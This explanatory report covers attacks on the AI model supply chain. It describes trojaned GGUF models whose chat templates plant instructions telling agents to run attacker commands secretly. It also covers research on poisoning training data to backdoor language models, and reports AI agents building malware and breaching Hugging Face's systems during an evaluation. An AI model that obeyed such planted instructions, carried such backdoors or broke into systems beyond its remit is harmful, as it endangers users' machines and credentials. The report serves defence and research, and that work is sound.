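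An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. It had put a Windows trojan at the end of each model file, after the weights, in a part that the software for running GGUF models never reads. The models therefore worked normally. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use an idle computer to mine cryptocurrency, but it could not start by itself. The files went up on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates with new ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Pasting that command into Windows PowerShell extracted the trojan and started it.

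The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no trojan. If the user's latest message included "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download a script and run it secretly. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

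Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories, but that did not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, under a different name and with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Hashes can identify copies like this one, but a user who checked the download against the hash on Mir2k's or timdedid's own page would have learned only that the download was complete.

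Anyone who had pinned the first version of Mir2k's models would have downloaded the trojan but not the template that led people to run it. A three-day cooldown, like the one PyPI recommends for packages, would also have helped if it counted from the latest change. Counting from the first upload would not have helped, because Mir2k waited until the models had gained users before adding the template.

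Almost nobody reads chat templates, according to the abstract of a talk at OWASP (2026), a software security conference, although they are short and a person who knows Jinja2 can read one in minutes. A command at the start of every answer is also hard to miss. After slow logins made Andres Freund suspicious of XZ Utils, he traced the backdoor partly by comparing two copies that should have matched. Comparing a chat template with the one from the model's original maker would similarly make extra instructions stand out.

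### Ordinary malware, unusual trust

These attackers mostly delivered ordinary malware, such as password stealers and reverse shells, and the usual defences work against it. A company can accept only safetensors files, refuse unreviewed custom code, and load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Default settings already block some attacks. On 24 November, a new account uploaded a fake Llama model that tried a malicious pickle, a template designed to break out of its restricted environment, and custom code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that current PyTorch blocks the pickle and Transformers blocks the template, so only the custom code could run, and only with the user's consent.

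JFrog, which discovered the case, concluded that an AI agent had built the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published its operator's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model that contained only custom code, with no weights or pickle file, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Both models sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that lets its servers write to the site would not have seen traffic to an unfamiliar address. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

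Virus scanning is less useful for models than for most downloads because models are so large. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation. One of the Mir2k models was based on a model with nine billion weights, which takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. A later article on that campaign, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

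The new problem is how much people trust these files. Zaban and Shani write that users and tools "frequently" treat material from AI repositories "as passive data". Many people who would hesitate to run a stranger's program will load a stranger's model. The template attacks go further, because the model passes on the attacker's request and the user or the agent carries it out. The software that loads the model behaves as designed, so developers have no faulty code to patch. Restricting what the agent may do helps, but restricting the template does not.

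Confirmed attacks are rare. Düzgün's five repositories amount to about one in 650,000. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, and the rate among those is about one in 45,000. But the scan covered a single day, so it missed everything Hugging Face had already removed, including the fake Llama model from two days earlier. Düzgün's published tool checks templates and hidden bytes, and if the scan did only that, it would not have caught a malicious pickle.

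Some published figures are much larger. The Next Web (2026) reports that by May 2026 the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is roughly 1.3% of the models, which is a reasonable estimate of how many deserve a closer look but a poor estimate of how many contain attacks, because a file can be flagged just for using a risky format.

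The attacks are also easy to repeat. Anyone can open an account, and Mir2k's account gained nearly 2,000 downloads in under a week despite having no reputation. The five models in Düzgün's scan were all described as "uncensored" or similar, meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The original makers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one have to trust a stranger. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that on 29 and 30 November attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages, and no models, to lure players of the game Roblox to ordinary malware elsewhere.

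So far these attackers have mostly had to attract victims to new repositories. LiteLLM's attackers took over a package that people already used, so the malicious versions spread within hours. A takeover of a popular model could spread similarly, because Hugging Face's libraries fetch the latest version unless the user pins one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset and stole credentials. OpenAI later said that the agents were its own models, running in an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed any public models.

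An infected model file is easier to repair than the computer it was on. Düzgün's tool can remove the trojan and the bad template from a GGUF file without changing the weights. This works because the attackers had not altered the weights, but no such tool can remove harmful behaviour stored in them.

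## Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

Developers can keep using a model after a security company flags it, because the warning does not take the model offline. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how often this happens. They started with the 16,977 models listed in January 2026 in a public database from Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models on Hugging Face. Some had files that could run code while loading, as malicious pickle files do, and others could run code while answering a request. The rest had extra operations built into their structure that change the model's answer when a trigger appears.

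Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each flagged model's exact name and checked which of the matching projects publish packages. They also looked up which Hugging Face models name a flagged model as their base, and which Spaces (small applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users) mention one.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
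| Packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivative models |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so the people who install one may never see the model's name. The true totals are probably higher, because a text search misses private code and programs that assemble the name while running. Google's team could count the Java packages that relied on Log4j because each package declares its dependencies, but programs rarely declare their models this way, so somebody has to search for the names.

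### How programs load them

To examine the code more closely, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories. They replaced every flagged name with the same placeholder, converted each file into a graph of where the name goes next, and used an algorithm to find the most common shapes in those graphs.

In the simplest pattern, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. Other programs first store the name in a variable or pass it to one of the developer's own functions. Some check a practical condition before loading the model, such as whether the machine already has a copy. None of the recurring patterns checked where the file came from, compared it with a known hash, or removed dangerous content before loading it. The algorithm looks for common patterns, so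 it could have missed a check that only a few projects make.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where code loads a flagged model and classed 553 as vulnerable. In 48 places the developer had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run, which is plainly risky. But the total is probably too high, because their rules also count calls that leave out a safety setting, even if the framework turns that setting on by default, as PyTorch has done since version 2.6. The same line of code can therefore be protected on one machine and exposed on another that has an older version of the framework. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that Keras, another framework, has a "safe mode" that is on by default for its current file format, although they also found ways to get malicious code past it. The reviewers who accepted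 Nguyen and colleagues' paper for a 2027 security conference noted that it offers no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses.

### One sentiment classifier

Apart from test models, the flagged model that appears most often in code is lxyuan/distilbert-student, as Nguyen and colleagues call it. It labels text as positive, neutral or negative, and its page lists 12 languages. Its maker trained it in May 2023 to imitate a larger model, and the training script saved the weights in PyTorch's pickle-based format. Protect AI flagged it because loading the file could run arbitrary code. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times.

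The model's name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including Spark NLP, a language-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating workflows. Five repositories publish container images with the model inside. Another 82 Spaces use the model, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 derivatives.

The page for lxyuan's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* helps to explain this spread. It has a few lines of Python that anyone can copy. Those lines specify no version or safety setting, so a program that includes them downloads whatever the repository holds at the time.

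The 449 repositories do not all face the same risk. In Activepieces, for example, the model's name is in a TypeScript file, and pickle is a Python format, so the plug-in probably calls a remote server to run the model. In that case, the user's machine never opens the suspicious file.

Only four of the 24 derivatives have moved to safetensors, the format that cannot call functions. The others kept the older pickle format, which is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Nguyen and colleagues report that the scanners had not checked most of the derivatives and had raised pickle warnings on several. They suggest that the original flaw may have spread.

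Harmful code in a flagged model is unlikely to have passed to models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning loads the original weights into memory, adjusts them and writes a new file. Any harmful code in the original file runs on the computer of the person doing the fine-tuning, but it is not part of the weights and would not normally end up in the new file. A backdoor in the weights could pass to the fine-tuned model, but these scanners do not look for backdoors.

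### What the counts show

A reference to a model does not mean that anyone has run it, let alone that an attacker has exploited it. The most-referenced model on the list is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Its name appears 976 times in 350 repositories, mostly in automated tests. This seems to be a wider pattern, since the code analysis kept only 817 repositories and excluded the rest because model names appeared only in their test files or non-Python files.

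The flags can also be wrong. Protect AI says in *4M Models Scanned* that it treats any possible code execution as unsafe, whatever the intent. The company had counted 51,700 flagged models by April 2025. Nguyen and colleagues obtained only about a third as many from its database, and they do not explain the difference.

JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but independent tests have also found many false alarms. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, and it flagged 177 of them. ModelScan, the open-source scanner behind Protect AI's database, wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless files it could read, but it could not read about 30% of the files in the test.

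A scanner that wrongly flags 4% of harmless models will raise mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. If one model in a thousand were malicious, far more than Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November, the scanner would raise about 40 false alarms for every real one. Scanners can do better by checking what a file does with a function instead of just the function's name. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that does this, and on their own benchmark it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

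False alarms matter most for the fine-tuning figures. The flagged model with the most derivatives is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from the company Ultralytics, with 100 of the 419 derivatives. JFrog uses YOLO models as its example of harmless code that scanners mistake for an attack. Scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives, although that number may be low if many of the others were never scanned. Similarly, of the 3,765 flagged models that name a base model, only 57 have a base that is also flagged.

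In this sample, a dangerous file spreads mainly when developers copy its name into code, and much less through fine-tuning. The 16,977 models are a poor measure of how many attacks are under way, but they are a useful test of how far a bad model could spread if nobody stopped it.

### What developers report

Scanner databases leave out what users of these models notice themselves. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar had already collected discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub and trained a classifier that identified 312,868 posts about security. They then read a sample and sorted 753 posts by problem and proposed solution.

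The large total is an overcount, since about 13% of the sampled posts turned out not to be about security. The definition of a security problem was also broad, and the most common group consisted of crashes and incompatibilities that many security teams would call ordinary bugs. Unsafe file loading came up 85 times, and developers repeatedly warned one another about pickle and recommended safetensors. One user called the Transformers library's automatic downloads a "security hole".

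Developers offered far fewer solutions for problems with models and data than for problems with outside packages and services. Problems with packages and services came up 339 times in the sample, and solutions came up 289 times. For models the figures were 164 and 33, and for data 77 and 6. The usual fix for a vulnerable package was to upgrade, remove or replace it, while for models people mostly suggested workarounds that don't change the model, such as rewriting the prompt or filtering the output.

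Some of these discussions work as an early warning. When attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into the Ultralytics package, users noticed that the version on PyPI did not match the public code, and developers of other affected projects began warning others. The main thread drew more than 150 interactions. But only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. Without one, an automatic tool has little to match against a project's parts.

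### Advisories, alerts and withdrawal

Software developers can learn about a bad package without following these discussions. A published advisory identifies the affected versions and any fixed version. Tools such as npm audit, pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare advisories with the packages a project declares and alert its developers to matches. If a package is malicious, the registry can withdraw it, as PyPI did with LiteLLM within hours.

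Models have a partial equivalent of advisories. Anyone can look up a model in Protect AI's database, which is now on the website of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one record, Palo Alto Networks (2025) marks a fine-tuned Llama model as "Suspicious" because it may run code while loading, and gives a threat code and the date of the last scan, 31 March 2025. A developer can learn from this that something may be wrong, but not whether the code is harmful or which version to use instead. Nguyen and colleagues recommend standard, machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which would let other tools pass on such warnings.

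Warnings appear mainly on a model's web page. Hugging Face scans files whenever someone changes a repository and shows the results beside them. It added JFrog's results in March 2025, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results had been added too. A program that downloads a model by name never displays that page. Protect AI pointed out this gap when Hugging Face scanned only pickle files, and Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that loading a flagged model still triggered no automatic warning. Protect AI and JFrog both sell companies products that block risky downloads.

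Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built on different frameworks often rely on the same few Hugging Face download functions. A check inside those functions could give a large share of users a free warning, whichever framework they had chosen. The check would work only if the flags were accurate, because developers who see warnings on one in four harmless models will soon ignore all warnings.

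Hugging Face withdraws models when someone shows they are malicious, as it did with the fake privacy filter and the models carrying a Windows trojan. A file that is only flagged stays online with a warning, and the company advises the owner to remove it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. This policy is reasonable while so many flags are wrong, because automatic removal would take down harmless models and break the programs that download them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". Other hubs offer less. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation that Kaggle scans user-uploaded models for malware, and PyTorch Hub mostly points to GitHub repositories, so it has no model files of its own to withdraw.

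A model like distilbert-student could be easier to fix than Log4j was. If the owner replaced the pickle file with a safetensors copy of the same weights, programs that call the model by name without pinning a version could get the safe file at their next download, without other maintainers having to pass the fix along. The container images would keep the old file until somebody rebuilt them, and the owners of the 20 derivatives still in the old format would each have to convert their own.

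## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment and its successors

Replacing distilbert-student's pickle file with a safetensors copy would remove any code in the file but leave the weights unchanged. A model's weights come from its training data, and strangers wrote most of the text that language models train on. An attacker can therefore try to change how a model behaves by publishing text for developers to collect, without touching the model hub.

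### Public web pages as a supplier

Much of this text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the open OLMo 3 models, and all the documents in FineWeb and DCLM, two other popular collections. Open-1B's 240 million web pages came from DCLM. A developer who adds a package to a program can at least look up its maintainers and history, but nobody does this for the people who wrote 240 million web pages.

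Before 2023, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

One attack works on image collections such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Everyone who uses them has to download the pictures from the original sites. When a site closes and its domain name expires, whoever buys the name decides what appears at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M. They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without sending any pictures back. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Poisoning much less than 0.01%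 of a collection can be enough to change a model's behaviour. When the team replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result, the model mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of attempts.

Package managers prevent this kind of switch by recording a hash of every file. LAION-400M had no hashes for its pictures. Two older datasets did, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, though three collections that other groups published later still had none. Hashes also work less well for web pictures than for packages, because websites constantly resize and recompress pictures, and a strict check would reject these harmless changes along with harmful ones. About 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures changed noticeably within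 a year of its release, but the researchers found nothing malicious in the sites they sampled.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which are taken on a public schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if somebody vandalises an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the snapshot keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues recommended taking articles in random order, or waiting before including an edit so that volunteers have time to undo it. Waiting works like the cooldown that PyPI recommends for new package releases.

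Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset they found a single domain that fit the pattern, and its new owner was only using it to show advertisements.

### Seventy-two models

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that text planted in a training dataset can change how the finished model behaves. The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and the finished models had hidden behaviours such as producing gibberish after a trigger. At that rate, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens to affect a model trained on a trillion, so larger models seemed safer.

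Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked the same trigger phrase to gibberish at random through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for 72 models in total.

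The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary texts to continue, with and without the trigger. They compared the continuations by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. No model had a reliable backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size had one with 250, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200.

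The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model works out as follows:

- Poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the larger model's, yet the larger model was no safer. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean text.

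Anthropic plotted the effect against the number of poisoned documents a model had already trained on. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, almost nothing happened for the first 100 to 125 documents, and then the gibberish increased steeply. Models with 500 poisoned documents reached that point about a quarter of the way through training, and those with 250 reached it a little past halfway. A model with only 100 didn't have enough poisoned documents to reach it.

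Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which makes an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the model's training from a copy saved halfway through and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They then trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly faded. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no general rule.

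The researchers told Fortune (2025) that a backdoor that produces gibberish after a secret phrase is unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. The largest model they trained was small by commercial standards, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes only that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

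### Is the number or the share what matters?

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an attacker could join a contractor's workforce instead of publishing web pages. Mercor, the data supplier that the LiteLLM attack affected, is such a contractor.

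Other fine-tuning experiments do not fit the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that makes a model more positive about a chosen subject. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and the researchers concluded that the share of poisoned examples mattered. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoning. Its clean examples were sequences of numbers, and the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. Replacing some of the clean sequences with ordinary instructions weakened the effect, and replacing all of them removed it.

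These results are hard to reconcile because the behaviours, data and models all differ. The 250-document figure is reliable for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A company cannot assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents would do no harm.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour that could do serious damage. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally rewarded them for completing command-line tasks.

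The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model, just as the makers of the fake Privacy Filter could change the command that their script fetched.

Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger with an everyday one. The rare trigger was a string of unusual symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The everyday trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. These paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release.

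They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts and let it try each prompt 32 times. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the harmful command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may come across a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The results after all the clean training were:

| Model size | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
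|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures cover repeated attempts, so the chance that a single request goes wrong is lower. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true averages are probably higher, because some prompts are likely to set off the behaviour more easily than others. Even 8% would be very high for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day on machines where ordinary file names contain the trigger.

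Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one. They were also about as good at writing commands as the clean one. Without the trigger, they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never produced it.

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents to find out whether larger models need more poison, while Hu and colleagues mostly fixed the poisoned share of the training data to find out whether a harmful action learned in pretraining would survive until the agent was in use. Hu's team's 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents.

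One of Hu's smaller experiments allows a closer comparison with Souly's. The team cut the poison to 0.0005% of the training text, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, which is close to Souly's 420,000 tokens. The rare trigger then worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, so the backdoor had almost, but not entirely, disappeared. With 20 times as much poison, the trigger worked on 0.8%. Chance evidently has a large effect at these levels, and the team trained only one model at each. Hu and colleagues did not test the everyday trigger with so little poison, although it was by far the more effective one at 0.1%.

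### Surviving the developer's own later training

Developers fine-tune a model before releasing it, and in Hu's experiments this clean fine-tuning at first made the backdoor work rather than removing it. The pretrained models rarely ran the harmful command because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests, and fine-tuning taught them that format. In the largest model, the attack using the everyday trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the final stage. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

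Some poisoned behaviours survive clean training better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested four in models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and three survived: producing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and favouring one product or false fact over another. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues thought their models might not have trained long enough to learn it.

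Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the effect of poisoning in larger models. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, models of every size preferred the favoured brand about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

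In Hu's experiments, by contrast, success rose with model size throughout. The two teams planted different behaviours, only Hu's needed a trigger, and the model sizes they tested barely overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. Nobody has published a test on models as large as the commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run one themselves by planting harmless backdoors in their own training data and measuring what remains at the end of training.

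### What the filters catch

Training text passes through several filters before it reaches a model, and most poisoning experiments skip them by adding the poison directly to the finished dataset. Graf and colleagues followed planted text through the whole process. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, looked for public comment sections, and replaced the comments in their own copies with planted text. Then they ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3.

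About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a crawled page would carry planted text into the training set:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters removed most of the planted comments, but they do not test for poison. They check whole pages for such things as length, language, repetition and general quality. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The same study found that text in automated advertisements did not get through at all, because the archive saves a page before the advertisements load.

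Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on every page with a comment section. They also combine their result with Souly's and estimate that getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would take attempts on 100,000 to one million web pages. Bots can manage that many, but the estimate depends on a comment having the same effect as one of Souly's documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of pages, 250 comments would be far too few.

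Gibberish is also the easiest poison to filter. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this step removed the effect of gibberish. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims, including the false ones.

Hu's poison would be harder to catch for the same reason. The documents that worked best were ordinary technical prose, which reached 92.7% with the everyday trigger. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent, which a filter could recognise by their format, reached only 3.2%. A filter could still search for the harmful command if its makers knew what to look for. But that would fail against the method Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Winter Soldier*, because the unwanted behaviour never appears in the training text. They propose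 a benign use for the method, in which the owner of a dataset plants such a behaviour to find out later who trained on the data.

Filters for fine-tuning data also miss poisoned examples, although these datasets are small enough to check more carefully. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, plus a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed more than half of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean catching every poisoned example with no false alarms.

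An imperfect filter can help, but it has to be very good. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get 2,500 into the raw collection, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. A larger attack takes more effort and is easier to notice, but somebody with a language model can now write 25,000 documents without much work.

Several simple measures might do more than another quality filter. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot sudden additions. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in their sample, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once. Their figures come from one open set of tools. The large AI companies may filter much better, but they don't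 publish their tools, so customers can't check.

### Poison outside the laboratory

The best evidence of an attempt to poison training data outside the laboratory concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for spreading propaganda online to influence chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers described this as the network's "potential intent".

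The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, is more certain about the intent. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models have absorbed it. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found citations to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, which developers often treat as one of their most reliable sources.

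Pages in Common Crawl still have to pass a developer's filters, which in Graf's simulation removed about 95% of the pages that reached them. The Pravda network has published so many pages that a small surviving share would still be a large number. But nobody has measured how much the network has changed any particular model. Propaganda of this kind also has no hidden trigger, so it is more like Graf's brand preferences, which faded with clean training, than Hu's backdoor.

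A chatbot repeating the network's claims is weaker evidence of poisoned training data than it seems, because many chatbots also search the web while answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Even Open-1B took a month to train, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. If the journalist deletes the page, a chatbot that relies on search should stop repeating the ranking once the search results update, but a claim learned in training remains in the model's weights.

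### A bad document and a bad code change

The XZ Utils attacker, known as Jia Tan, spent more than two years building trust before publishing the backdoor. Someone poisoning web data doesn't need that trust, because no maintainer has to approve a web page before a crawler copies it. But Jia Tan needed only one bad release, while a poisoner needs hundreds of documents or more and cannot choose which of them a developer will keep. Anthropic considers this the attacker's real difficulty, and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defenders start looking.

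Code review gives defenders advantages that data filtering does not. A code reviewer sees only the lines that changed and who changed them, whereas a new web page has no earlier version to compare it with. The reviewer can also ask what each line does, and the answer does not depend on other people's files. One of Hu's poisoned documents might look like a dull technical note that mentions a strange command, and alone it would probably do nothing. The harm comes from training on many such notes, so a careful reader might reasonably let one through.

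Reversing the damage is harder still. Linux distributions could remove the XZ backdoor by going back to an older version. Developers save copies of a model during training, and in principle they could return to the last copy made before the model saw any poison. But if 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, the first would appear on average about 0.4% of the way through training. In a run as long as Open-1B's 29.5 days, that is less than three hours after the start, so going back to a clean copy would mean repeating almost all of the training.

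Further training on clean data is cheaper, but the backdoor faded only slowly in Souly and colleagues' experiments and largely survived in Hu and colleagues'. A developer who does not know the trigger also cannot easily check whether the backdoor is gone. Meanwhile, other companies may already have built their own models from the poisoned one.

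## Can a buyer find a backdoor hidden in a model's weights?

Companies that build on a poisoned model rarely see its training data. Most receive the finished weights, and many receive only a web interface. A buyer who distrusts an ordinary program can hire reverse engineers to examine it, even without the source code. A compiled program is a list of instructions, which they can translate into a form people can read, as researchers did with the hidden code in XZ Utils. AI models can now do part of this work cheaply. Quesma's *lighttpd backdoor detect negative2* tests whether they wrongly report a backdoor in a clean compiled copy of the web server lighttpd. At least 16 models passed every run, at an average cost of 1 to 54 cents. The test covers only one program and does not measure how many real backdoors the models would find.

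Nobody can yet translate a whole model into readable rules. Even in a model as small as Open-1B, almost all the weights contribute to every answer, so a planted behaviour may not be confined to one place. A buyer can test the model, but only on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

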